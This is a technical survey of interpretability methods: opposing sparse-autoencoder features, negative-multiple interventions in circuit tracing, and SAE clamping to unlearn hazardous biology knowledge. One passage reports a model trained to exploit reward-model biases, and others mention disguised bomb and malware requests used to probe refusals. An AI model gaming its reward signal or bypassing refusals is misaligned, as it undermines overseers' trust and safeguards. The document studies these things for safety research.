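Some features in nonnegative dictionaries have a partner whose decoder points in nearly the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues found such pairs among the ten most frequently active features of SAEs for GPT-2 small. The less active member of a pair always seemed uninterpretable. They guessed that training had gone wrong and that this member only cancelled false activations of the other.

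Sun and colleagues found evidence against that guess. For each feature they looked for the partner with the highest value of

(cosine of the two encoders) × (cosine of the two decoders)

A perfectly opposite pair scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. Most features that were active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, in both GPT-2 and Gemma, with both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs. The researchers then removed the directions of all the dense features from the model's states and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features, which suggests that the pairs describe real two-sided directions in the model.

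In theory, rare features should differ from dense ones. According to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), the best nonnegative dictionary uses one feature for a variable that is off more than half the time and two features with opposite decoders for a denser variable, but these pairs disappear in dictionaries that allow negative activations. The example feature is active on 2% of tokens, well inside the range for a single feature.

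When two features point in nearly opposite directions, giving one a negative value is almost the same as switching the other on. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) shows this clearly in a toy model whose true features are known. Features 1 and 8 are such a pair (cosine −0.9998), and the dictionary has only one unit for both. That unit is active on every sample that contains feature 1 and on none that contains only feature 8. When only feature 8 is present, the unit's activation is already zero, so neither ablating it nor multiplying it by −5 has any effect. When feature 1 is present, multiplying the activation by a negative factor removes feature 1 and writes feature 8 in its place. If the output changes, an experimenter cannot tell whether removing feature 1 or adding feature 8 caused it.

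Even a real partner may not have a fixed meaning. For some pairs, the opposite of a topic seems to be whatever other topic the text contains. Sun and colleagues studied one such pair in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. In one text, one feature followed facts about casinos and the other followed a search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features followed healthcare and a press conference. The researchers also steered the model towards each member of various pairs and asked a language model to judge which member's examples the continuation resembled. For 11 of the best-performing pairs, the judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53–80% unclear when they came from other texts.

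### Features without a natural opposite

Evidence from vision models also suggests that recognisable opposites become rarer deeper in a network. In the image classifier InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues compared the images that most excite a feature with those that drive its pre-activation furthest below zero. In the first layer, the two sets look like opposites. For example, a feature excited by orange above black is inhibited by black above orange. Deeper in the network, a well-known curve detector responds negatively to curves with the opposite orientation. In late layers, where features respond to whole objects and scenes, the pairing looks arbitrary.

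They tested this impression on people, using 15 features from each of an early, a middle and a late layer. Participants saw six images that excited a feature and had to pick, from nine others, the one that excited it most and the one that inhibited it most. They could learn to find the inhibiting image for the early layer but not for the middle or late one. These features were directions found by clustering, not units of a sparse dictionary, and a person's failure to see an opposite doesn't prove that the network doesn't use it. Still, the result fits the audit by Wieciech and colleagues, and the features that researchers usually steer in language models resemble the late ones more than the early ones.

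### Whether positive and negative edits mirror each other

A feature could have opposite effects when increased and decreased, even if nobody can name its negative side. Researchers test this by comparing edits in both directions. Multiplying an activation a by M changes it by (M − 1)a, so the equal and opposite edit multiplies it by 2 − M, not −M. For example, a factor of 5 changes the activation by +4a and a factor of −3 changes it by −4a, whereas −5 changes it by −6a. The counterpart of zero ablation is doubling the activation.

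Let L be the part of the output's response that reverses when the edit reverses, and Q the part that doesn't. The two edits then produce

change after +δ = L + Q
change after −δ = −L + Q

If L dominates, the effects are mirror images of each other. Q includes most of the general damage to the model's predictions and, when the edit is large, most of the shrinkage from normalisation.

In *Steering single features* (2026), a blog post about a model of gene activity in cells, positive and negative multipliers changed the activity of the same kinds of genes in opposite directions, though not by equal amounts. Multiplying a B-cell feature by 2 raised the activity of genes for B-cell signalling, and multiplying it by −2 lowered it. A feature for defence against viruses had the reverse of the effect its label suggests, since multiplying it by 5 lowered the activity of antiviral genes and multiplying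 it by −5 raised it. The two features were favourable choices because they had been picked for having the fewest biological labels in their groups.

In a larger test with controls, Wieciech and colleagues set 146 of their signed features to a range of positive and negative values that the features take on ordinary text, in 12 contexts each. They correlated the changes in the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens at the two extremes and reversed the sign, so that a score of 1 means perfect mirror images. The average score was 0.83 overall and ranged from 0.52 to 0.97 across the six combinations of model and site. Signed features from AbsTopK dictionaries scored 0.83 to 0.99.

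Adding and subtracting random directions of the same size gave scores from −0.35 to −0.49. Both changes had partly the same effect on the predictions, so Q outweighed L. The same happened with pairs of nonnegative features that had nearly opposite decoders, which scored between −0.38 and −0.71. By contrast, the dense pairs of Sun and colleagues could steer a text towards either of two topics. The two tests used different models, and one measured the whole distribution over next tokens while the other measured the topic of a passage.

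The signed features had learned to take negative values, and the tests kept them within their natural range. Neither is true of an ordinary nonnegative feature set to −5 times its activation, so the high scores don't carry over to it. The results for random directions are a more relevant warning for that case. If subtracting a feature's direction makes an answer less likely, and adding the same amount does too, the drop probably comes from the disturbance rather than the loss of the feature.

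## Why circuit-tracing experiments use negative multiples

Ameisen and colleagues usually tested an attribution graph by setting features in the original model to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero often changed the answer too little. They call their choice of multiples "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the same method in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

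A negative multiple can be good evidence when setting a feature to zero removes only part of a mechanism, because the negative value may compensate for the part that remains. But if zeroing has little effect because the feature contributes little, a negative value makes the feature look more important than it is.

### Constrained patching

A feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many layers, so an experimenter has to decide where to change it. Changing it at every layer while the model runs would count part of the change twice. Suppose a layer-1 feature adds 4 units to the MLP outputs of both layer 2 and layer 3, and half of the layer-3 contribution comes through layer 2's output. If the experimenter subtracts 4 at layer 2, the layer-3 output falls by 2 on its own. Subtracting 4 at layer 3 as well makes its total drop 6 instead of 4.

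Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the MLP outputs, attention patterns and feature activations.
2. Choose a feature, a factor M and a range of layers. For each layer ℓ in the range, add (M − 1) a d_ℓ to the recorded MLP output, where a is the feature's activation and d_ℓ is its decoder direction for that layer.
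3. Fix the MLP outputs in the range at these new values, so that no MLP there can react to the change.
4. Run the rest of the model from the end of the range. The later MLPs react to the altered residual stream, but every attention head keeps its original pattern.

In the example, zero ablation now lowers the output of layer 3 by exactly 4.

The drawback is that the experimenter must choose the layer where the range ends, which the researchers call the intervention layer. Ending the range early leaves out whatever the feature writes to later layers, but ending it late freezes the MLPs through which the feature acts. For example, a change to a layer-1 feature may alter a layer-3 feature, but if the range extends to layer 5, the altered layer-3 feature can't change the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5. If the range covered the whole model, all the MLP outputs would be fixed and the experiment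 would reveal nothing about how the model responds.

Ameisen and colleagues try several intervention layers. For each supernode in their main example, they report the one that suppressed the answer most.

They also describe an alternative, iterative patching, in which the experimenter recomputes the transcoder's features inside the range. A changed layer-1 feature alters layer-2 features, which alter layer-3 features, and so on. At the end of the range, the resulting state goes back into the model. This method includes the knock-on effects that constrained patching blocks, but it computes them with the transcoder instead of the original MLPs, and errors from repeated encoding and decoding accumulate. It also changes many features at once, which makes it less suitable for testing a particular edge.

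### An acronym and a sum

The main example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for each word activate features for its initial, such as "say _A", where the underscore stands for any letter. The initial features then activate features for longer parts of the acronym. The researchers multiplied every feature in a supernode by −1. Reversing the features for a word weakened the features for its initial, as expected from the graph.

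Reversing "say _A", however, had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required a factor of −5. Ameisen and colleagues explain that supernodes need different factors because their outgoing edges differ in strength. The "say _A" supernode has one feature, while "say D_" has six, and "say _A" affects the answer mostly through a later supernode, "say DA_".

The second example is the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graph shows one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. The researchers again used a factor of −1. Reversing the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit pathway but left the features for a sum near 92 mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91. Reversing the features for the approximate size of either number weakened the size estimate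 but didn't affect the last-digit pathway.

These results support the claim that the pathways are separate. The particular wrong digits are harder to interpret, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into them. An answer of 98 could mean that the model added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but by the same logic reversing the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, and it gave 91.

Lindsey and colleagues studied how a model predicts the publication year in an academic citation. The model adds a volume number that ends in 6 to a year that ends in 9. When they replaced the "6 + 9" feature with the "9 + 9" feature, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit follows from 9 + 9, so this result is easier to interpret than the effect of reversing a feature, and it shows more about what the features represent.

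### Inhibition and injection in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues define inhibition as clamping features to a negative multiple of their original value. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", inhibiting the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals. It weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged. Inhibiting the features for the word "capital" weakened the "say a capital" features but not the Texas features. An edit that merely disrupted the model would probably have weakened both groups each time.

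Inhibition also had large effects in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Inhibiting features related to these biases cut the model's chance of adding an unrequested rhyme about the task after a requested poem from about 48% to about 12%. After a question about law schools, 42% of the model's continuations recommended calling the emergency services and 56% encouraged voting. In 50 samples with inhibition, these shares fell to 6% and 0%.

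The researchers also needed unusually large values when they switched features on. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym, they inhibited the antonym features and set the synonym features to six times their activation on a prompt that asks for a synonym. The intervention began to work at about four times that activation in English, French and Chinese. In another experiment, they had to set a "make a bomb" feature to ten times the activation it reached later to make the model refuse a disguised request immediately.

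Lindsey and colleagues needed high steering strengths when they studied how the model decides whether it knows an answer. They conclude from this that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

Clamping features to zero was enough to change the model's output in at least one case. After the disguised request for bomb-making instructions, the model began to comply, then started its next sentence with "However" and refused. With attention frozen, clamping the "new sentence" features to zero mostly removed the "However", and the model refused directly. When the researchers made the same edit but let the attention patterns change, the model went on complying, so the conclusion about refusal depended on how they treated attention.

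### How large a factor would make up for a missing part

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features often do play the roles shown in the graph, but that the interventions capture those roles incompletely. A simple calculation shows how a negative factor could compensate. Suppose that a concept contributes an amount C to a later feature or logit, and that the edit reaches only a share p of this amount. If contributions add up, multiplying the edited part by M changes the total by (M − 1)pC. To cancel the whole contribution, the factor must be

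M = 1 − 1/p

If the edit reaches everything (p = 1), a factor of zero is enough. If it reaches half, the factor must be −1, and if it reaches a sixth, −5. An experimenter can test this account by finding the part the edit misses and checking whether zero is enough when that part is edited too, as it should be.

The missing part could be in other features, in the error term or in layers outside the patched range. Later components could also compensate for the edit, or the feature could act by changing attention. Testing these possibilities requires different experiments.

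### Similar features

A large dictionary often divides one concept among several features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features were more specific in larger dictionaries. Grouping features into supernodes reduces this problem, but the researchers do this by hand and may miss some.

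If six features contribute equally to a logit, multiplying one of them by −5 changes the logit as much as setting all six to zero. Multiplying one by −5 makes that feature look decisive, whereas setting all six to zero shows that the concept they represent matters and that each feature supplies a sixth of its effect.

Feature contributions aren't always additive. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that removing one cause at a time will miss causes that are each sufficient for the same effect. If either of two features is enough to produce an answer, setting only one to zero doesn't change the answer, so neither will seem to matter.

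An experimenter can test for duplicates without negative values by setting a growing group of similar features to zero. If duplicates are why zeroing one feature fails, the effect should become large once the group includes all of them. If each feature is sufficient alone, zeroing them together should also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

### The error term

The edit also leaves the error term in place. In the largest cross-layer transcoders, the normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. If the error term held a fifth of a concept's contribution, a factor of −0.25 would cancel it, so an average share of that size can't explain a factor of −5.

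The share could be much larger for a particular concept. The reconstruction error is also squared, as in the training loss, so an error of 21.7% means the error vector is nearly half as long as the MLP output (√0.217 ≈ 0.47). In an extreme case, Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request for malware written in scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which left almost no features to edit.

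An experimenter could test this explanation by setting the features to zero and also replacing the error terms with those from a matched prompt that lacks the concept. If zeroing the features works only when the error terms are replaced too, the original error terms held the missing part of the concept. A larger dictionary would be a less clear test. It reduces the error but also divides concepts among more features, so the experimenter might only exchange one problem for the other.

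### Layers outside the range

With constrained patching, the original MLPs recompute their outputs after the intervention layer. Some of these MLPs may reproduce the feature's contribution, for instance by reading the concept from the token's embedding, which the edit leaves in the residual stream. Setting the feature to zero in the early layers then removes only what those layers wrote.

The experimenter can test this by keeping M at zero and moving the intervention layer. If the missing part is in later layers, the effect should grow as the range expands to include them. The test stops working once the range includes the features that carry the effect. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mainly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect on the answer to level off before layer 13 and then shrink.

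Per-layer transcoders seem to avoid this problem because each of their features writes to only one layer. But a contribution that a cross-layer transcoder assigns to one feature may then be spread over a series of features. In the earlier Copenhagen example, the per-layer graph had a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. An experimenter would have to set all of them to zero, so the problem would be several similar features instead of omitted layers.

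### Self-repair

Later components may also compensate for an edit, which researchers call self-repair. Ameisen and colleagues mention that components inactive on the original run could become active and dampen the effect. If setting a feature to zero lowers a logit by 2 and later components add 1.5 back, the net drop is only 0.5. Multiplying the feature by −5 instead lowers the logit by 12 directly. If later components can still add only 1.5, the net drop is 10.5.

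Self-repair differs from similar features, error terms and omitted layers because the remaining contribution appears or grows only after the edit, rather than being fully present on the original run. To check for it, the experimenter can compare activations before and after setting the feature to zero, looking for later features that support the same answer and have become stronger. Holding those features at their original values and repeating the edit should make setting the feature to zero more effective. This would not help if the remaining contribution came from the error term or from a duplicate feature that never changed.

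Constrained patching prevents some forms of self-repair, because MLPs inside the patched range can't respond to the intervention and attention heads can't shift their attention to other tokens. If self-repair explains why zero ablation has weak effects in these experiments, it must occur after the intervention layer.

### Effects that pass through attention

Some features matter because they change where the model attends. Freezing attention patterns removes this effect, whether the feature is multiplied by −5, zero or any other factor.

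In the graph for the acronym prompt, the word "National" has little influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns. They also studied a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They found that freezing attention locked the model's answer, but when attention could change, activating "correct answer" features on option C made the model choose C.

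To find such effects, the experimenter has to repeat the intervention without freezing the attention patterns. If setting the feature to zero then works, the original test failed because the patterns were frozen, and a larger negative factor would have been the wrong remedy.

### Answers that start far ahead

A zero edit may also capture the whole mechanism and still leave the answer unchanged because the feature contributes little. The model gave "DAG" a probability of 99.2%, which makes it 124 times as likely as all other answers together. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit for "DAG", and the edit doesn't affect the other logits. The probability then changes as follows:

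| Factor | Change in the logit | Probability of "DAG" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| 0 | −1 | 97.9% |
| −1 | −2 | 94.4% |
| −5 | −6 | 23.5% |

The effect is minor at −1 and clear at −5, similar to the result for "say _A", but this case involves no duplicate, error term or self-repair.

The same feature would seem more important on a prompt where the model is less certain. For example, the model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" 65% of the time. Removing a contribution of 1 from that logit would lower the probability to 41%.

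Measuring logits instead of the final answer helps to identify when a feature's contribution is small. If setting the feature to zero lowers the logit by the amount the graph predicts, the graph accounts for the effect, and a negative factor only amplifies that contribution. If the logit drops much less than predicted, self-repair or an error in the graph is more likely.

### Effects that the method guarantees

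When an intervention weakens the features that the graph predicted, the method may be part of the reason. Ameisen and colleagues note that, with attention frozen, the predicted direct effect is certain to appear if the intervention layer is the layer that the target reads from. Experiments therefore confirm a direct edge almost automatically, and only the knock-on effects test the graph.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, effects beyond the intervention layer can differ from the graph's predictions because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect may not exist in the original model. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

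Confirming each link separately doesn't establish the whole chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* states that causal dependencies in neural networks are generally not transitive. For example, suppose feature A supplies 2 of feature B's activation of 10, and feature C stays active as long as B is above 5. Removing A lowers B to 8, and removing B switches C off, but removing A leaves C unchanged.

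A factor of −5 would hide this because it would lower B by 12, which would switch off both B and C. The experimenter therefore has to measure A's effect on C directly, with A set to zero as well as to a negative value.

### Ablation checks and steering demonstrations

The experiments that measure how well graphs predict the original model are separate from the demonstrations that use negative factors. In one check, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence through all paths in the graph predicted the change best, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

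A similar check produced the rank correlation of 0.72 given earlier for effects on other features. The edits covered the layers from the feature's own layer to two layers later. Few pairs had a large predicted influence but no measured effect, so complete self-repair seems to have been uncommon. But a rank correlation would stay the same if self-repair halved every effect, so it can't rule out partial self-repair.

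The cosine similarity of about 0.8 given above comes from tests in which the researchers perturbed earlier features in both the original model and the graph's version of it. These changes also gave a normalised squared error of about 0.4 one layer later. The researchers also tried adding random directions and features' encoder directions. Larger dictionaries didn't bring the two models' responses closer together and showed signs of making the mismatch slightly worse.

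These figures don't measure how accurately a graph predicts at −1 or −5. The squared error depends on the size of the perturbation, so predictions that are accurate for small edits may be less accurate for large ones.

The demonstrations with negative factors are coarser. The researchers usually change a whole supernode and check only whether other groups become stronger or weaker. They usually select the layer with the largest effect, and they adjust the factor until the output changes. With this much freedom, they could find a setting that changes the answer even if the graph were partly wrong. Lindsey and colleagues limited that freedom by labelling and grouping the features before they measured any effects. They also say that their published cases are successes, and that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

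### Later experiments and open tools

Researchers outside Anthropic can now run similar experiments. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied the method to a mechanism that earlier work had identified, which gives an independent account to compare with the graph. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, announced that the circuit tracer on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, supported interventions. The same update added graphs for Qwen3 4B, an open model. To compare replacement values fairly with these tools, a researcher would need to change the factor while keeping the features, layers and treatment of attention the same.

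In a 2026 example on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research, researchers used negative steering to distinguish two features that both seemed to represent green. One was connected to later features for the colour's hexadecimal code, which web pages use to specify colours, and the other to features for a wider range of colour names, including a "say green" feature. These connections suggested that the first feature would matter for questions about the code but not for questions about the colour of grass.

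When the researchers steered the first feature negatively on the prompt "What is the hex value of green?", the model's answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). This supports the predicted link to colour codes. Blue may have been the next most likely answer, so the result doesn't show that blue is the feature's opposite. Setting the feature to zero on the same prompt would show whether the feature is necessary for the model to produce the code for green.

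## Unlearning experiments in which zero had no effect and negative values did

In October 2024, a few months before the circuit-tracing studies, Farrell and colleagues compared zero with negative values in experiments on unlearning, which means making a model lose one area of knowledge and keep the rest. They held one feature at a series of values from 0 down to −200 on the same prompt. Setting the feature to zero had no visible effect, but setting it to −20 reversed the model's answer. They concluded that negative values are necessary and that zero ablation is ineffective.

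### How the experiment measured knowledge

Farrell and colleagues tested two small chat models from Google, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it, on WMDP-bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions used as a proxy measure of hazardous knowledge in biology. Each question has four options, so guessing gets about a quarter of the questions right. To exclude lucky guesses, the researchers put the options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly every time. This left 172 questions for gemma-2b-it and 522 for gemma-2-2b-it.

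The filter is strict, but on 39 of the 172 questions, gemma-2b-it still chose the right option in all 24 orders when the prompt left out the question. The longest option is correct for 42% of the questions in the whole set, and the model tends to pick options such as "All of the above". An edit that disturbed these habits would lower the score without affecting the model's knowledge of biology.

To measure side effects, the researchers used questions from MMLU on history, geography, computer science and ageing, filtered in the same way. They also measured how much worse the edited model predicted 50,000 tokens of web text.

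### One feature from 0 to −200

Feature 9163 comes from an SAE on layer 9 of gemma-2b-it, which has 18 layers. It responds to text about evolution, natural selection and adaptation. Farrell and colleagues picked a test question on a similar topic, in which the feature is active mainly on option A, the correct answer. They then clamped the feature only where it was active.

At 0, the model still gave option A a probability above 99%, and little changed down to −5. Between −10 and −15, A became less likely and C more likely. At about −18 to −20, the model gave C a probability above 99%. More negative values made little further difference.

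Farrell and colleagues report that the logits, like the probabilities, began to shift only between −10 and −15. The flat start therefore doesn't seem to be an effect of measuring probabilities, even though the logit of an answer far in the lead can fall a long way before its probability moves. If the later layers had responded in proportion to the edit, the logits would have moved steadily from the start. The response looks more like a threshold, so zero ablation doesn't seem to have produced a weaker version of the same effect.

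The value that worked, −20, is also far outside the feature's normal range. Its magnitude is almost twice the highest activation the researchers recorded on the test questions, which was 10.88. On web text, the highest was 2.6.

Side effects were small in this range. The MMLU score didn't drop for clamps down to −30. For clamps below −20, the added loss on web text grew by several orders of magnitude but stayed very low in absolute terms. A clamp that acts only where the feature is active can do little harm to the model's overall performance on text where the feature is rarely active, however much it disrupts the model when it acts.

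When the answer options were reordered, the clamp made the model answer wrongly in 19 of the 24 possible orders. It answered correctly in the other five, compared with about six expected from guessing. For other features and questions, the number of wrong orders ranged from 2 to 24. Farrell and colleagues point out that an edit might destroy the knowledge, in which case the model should guess, or replace it with something false, in which case the model should choose the same wrong answer in every order. The near-certain C looks more like a replacement than a guess. Testing this would require moving the content of option C to another letter and checking whether the model still chooses it. If the model kept choosing the letter C instead, that would suggest a bias towards the letter rather than a false belief.

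The general conclusion that clamping to zero is ineffective is based on this sweep of one feature on one question. For the larger experiments on gemma-2b-it, the researchers chose features by attribution and then checked whether clamping each one at −20 changed an answer. This procedure finds features that work at −20, but it can't show whether other features would have worked at zero.

### Groups of features compared with fine-tuning

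A single feature covers only a few questions, so Farrell and colleagues also clamped groups of 10, 20 or 50 features in gemma-2-2b-it. They looked for features that were often active on text about hazardous biology but active on no more than about 1% of tokens in Wikipedia articles. They compared the results with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which fine-tunes the model's weights to distort its internal states on the unwanted text and leave them unchanged on ordinary text.

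Clamping and RMU could lower accuracy on the biology questions by similar amounts. Clamping lowered accuracy on the unrelated questions more than RMU did, but seemed to add less loss on web text. Clamping ten features added less loss than clamping 20 or 50. The researchers judged that the side effects of clamping were similar to RMU's or larger, and that either the dictionaries or the interventions would have to improve.

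RMU is also an imperfect standard of forgetting. After RMU, gemma-2b-it answered "A" on 62% of the questions, compared with 25% before. Loss of knowledge alone would not explain this shift toward one letter.

### Replacing the direction and keeping the trigger

A feature's encoder determines when a clamp acts, and its decoder direction determines what the clamp writes into the state. The encoder alone could explain the results, because it might detect biology questions, after which any large vector would prevent the model from answering. Farrell and colleagues took this possibility from a study of RMU by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai, who had recovered a significant fraction of the supposedly lost knowledge by projecting a single direction out of an RMU model's activations.

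To separate the two parts, Farrell and colleagues paired each original feature with another feature chosen at random, and clamped the random one to a large negative value whenever the original was active. The edit therefore happened on the same tokens and was about the same size, but it changed the activations along an unrelated feature's direction.

In gemma-2-2b-it, with ten features at layer 3, the random directions were much worse at unlearning and added more loss on web text. If general damage had caused the wrong biology answers, the random directions, which did more of it, should have produced more wrong answers. They produced fewer, so the original directions must have affected something more specific.

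In gemma-2b-it, random directions worked as well as the real ones. The encoder seems to have provided all the precision, and the decoder only needed to supply a large vector. The features in this test came from a set that the researchers had selected for causing no errors on the unrelated MMLU questions. Such features stay inactive outside the target subject, which keeps side effects low even if the vector they add is purely disruptive.

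This also helps to explain an earlier check in the same model. When Farrell and colleagues clamped random features that were active on the question about natural selection, some had no effect and others changed the answer but had large side effects. Only the biology features changed it with few side effects. Their advantage could come entirely from when they are active, rather than from their directions, because each feature also determined when it was clamped. A feature that responds to the layout of multiple-choice questions, for example, would disturb history questions too.

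The sweep from 0 to −200 was in gemma-2b-it, the model in which the direction made no difference. The control changed a whole set of features, so it doesn't show what happened with feature 9163 alone. A direct test would use 9163 as the trigger, write another feature's direction at −20, and see whether C still replaces A. The difference in results can't be attributed to the models, because the two tests also used different layers, dictionaries and ways of choosing features.

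### Spread-out knowledge or an overwritten state

Setting a feature to zero may fail where setting it to −20 works because the knowledge is spread over many features, as with the duplicate features discussed in the previous section. If so, steering in a random direction should do little, and setting enough of the related features to zero should also change the answer.

The other explanation is that a large vector overwrites the state, so later layers can no longer extract the necessary information. If so, a random direction should work about as well as the feature's direction, and the size required should depend on the norm of the state, not on the feature's usual activation. Setting the whole group to zero should do little. The sign shouldn't matter much either. Clamping feature 9163 at a high positive value should also disrupt the answer, whereas under the first explanation it should support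 the answer or leave it unchanged.

The random-direction test in gemma-2-2b-it counts against the second explanation for that model but doesn't establish the first. Subtracting a large multiple of a feature's direction might add a specific but misleading signal that a random direction wouldn't carry. The model would then answer wrongly because of what the edit added, even if the feature had never contributed to the right answer. Setting the ten features to zero together would help distinguish these cases, but the clamp values that Farrell and colleagues label in their comparison of groups range from −1 to −100.

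Very large negative values illustrate the second explanation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), setting any one of three features to −1000 broke the model's output on a prompt asking it to explain an engine. Because all three features produced the same failure, it reveals little about what any of them does. Clamping any two of the three at −500 also broke the engine explanation but left most recipes and tyre instructions readable. Some tasks therefore tolerate a disturbance that ruins others, so a side-effect test made up of easy tasks can miss the damage.

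In the same paper, text quality fell sharply when one of these features in Qwen3-1.7B was set to −1000 instead of −500. The share of texts that passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary dropped from about 90% to 29%. An automatic detector for broken text flagged only 10% of the texts at −1000, so it missed most of the decline.

### Larger clamps and better triggers

Later unlearning methods lowered accuracy further, mostly by using larger clamps and choosing more carefully when to apply them. In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tested two clamping methods at layer 7 of gemma-2-2b, the base model without chat training. Clamp Prime raises the trigger slightly above zero. Its best setting clamped five biology features to −300 wherever they passed the trigger. Refusal Clamp monitors ten biology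 features without editing them. If any of them rises above 0.05, it sets a different feature, which an automatic labelling system had linked to refusing requests, to −500.

| Version of gemma-2-2b | Accuracy on WMDP-bio | Accuracy on MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime, −300 | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp, −500 | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Refusal Clamp came closest to the 25% accuracy expected from guessing, although it never changes a biology feature. When biology features activate, it sets a feature labelled as refusal to a large negative value. In effect, this repeats the random-direction control, since the edit is in a direction unrelated to biology, and it worked better than editing the biology features themselves. The label doesn't explain this result, because a large negative value on a feature that promotes refusal should make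 the model less inclined to refuse. Khoriaty and colleagues also attacked the edited model by searching for a string of text that would force it to give a chosen answer. The model kept producing gibberish, as did the RMU model. The edit was robust in a sense, but the gibberish suggests that it damaged more than the model's knowledge of biology, since a model that had only forgotten some biology would still write sentences.

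Khoriaty and colleagues rank the methods by a single score, which multiplies the share of above-chance accuracy kept on MMLU by the share lost on WMDP-bio. Refusal Clamp scores 0.82, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80. Refusal Clamp ranks first even though it damaged general knowledge the most, and it scores about 0.02 higher than a method that did no such damage.

Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, moved the trigger from single tokens to whole texts. Their method, Dynamic SAE Guardrails, works as follows:

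1. For each feature, compare its mean squared activation on the unwanted text with that on Wikipedia text. From the features with the highest ratios, select those with the largest values on the unwanted text.
2. For a new text, count the share of tokens on which at least one selected feature is active.
3. If this share is higher than in 95% of Wikipedia texts, set every selected feature to −c on every token, including tokens where it was inactive. Otherwise, change nothing.

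The researchers tried values of c from 10 to 500 on gemma-2-2b-it but did not test zero. Among settings that kept at least 99% of the model's MMLU accuracy, the best for WMDP-bio clamped 20 features at −500 and lowered accuracy on the 522 filtered questions from 100% to 29.6%. RMU lowered it to 50.0%, and the older method of Farrell and colleagues lowered it to 59.2% with five features at −200. The score for general conversation didn't fall, as one would expect if the clamp stays off in ordinary conversation.

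Most of the advantage over the older method comes from the trigger, which decides once per text whether to clamp. When Muhamed and colleagues clamped features token by token, values beyond −100 also removed the biology answers but lowered MMLU accuracy. The per-text trigger let them use these large values without that loss of accuracy. The method worked about equally well anywhere between −100 and −500. This could happen because the clamp adds a vector that overwrites the state, or because a specific effect has reached its limit.

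The method selects features using a measure suited to zero ablation, but edits them with a negative clamp. Muhamed and colleagues justify squared activation with a proof that it is proportional to the effect of zero ablation if the output responds linearly between zero and the feature's normal value. They note that clamping a feature with activation a to −c changes the relevant quantity from a² to (a + c)². If the output is equally sensitive to two features with activations of 4 and 1, zero ablation of the first has 16 times the effect of zero ablation of the second. With c = 500, the ratio is 504² to 501², a difference of about 1%. A feature's activation is therefore almost useless for predicting the clamp's effect, even if the linear assumption held so far from the normal range.

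The activations also hardly affect the vector the method adds. Every token of a flagged text receives nearly the same one, about −500 times the sum of 20 feature directions. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, that vector has a length of about 2,240. The method amounts to a text classifier followed by a fixed steering vector. It may be a good safeguard, but its success isn't evidence that the 20 features carry the knowledge in normal operation.

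The replacement values have grown by more than an order of magnitude since the first sweep:

| Method | When it acts | What it changes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farrell and colleagues, one feature | where the feature is active | feature 9163 | 0 to −200; answer reversed near −20 |
| Farrell and colleagues, groups | where each feature is active | 10, 20 or 50 features | −1 to −100 |
| Clamp Prime | where each feature passes a small threshold | 5 biology features | −300 |
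| Refusal Clamp | where any of 10 biology features exceeds 0.05 | 1 refusal feature | −500 |
| Dynamic SAE Guardrails | on every token of a flagged text | 20 features | −500 |

### Suppressing an answer without removing the knowledge

These clamps don't change the model's weights. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge that the original knowledge is still there, and Khoriaty and colleagues add that anyone with access to the weights can remove the clamp. Such methods can therefore only protect a model that its owner runs for others. Even then, a wrong answer doesn't show that the clamp stops the model from using the knowledge.

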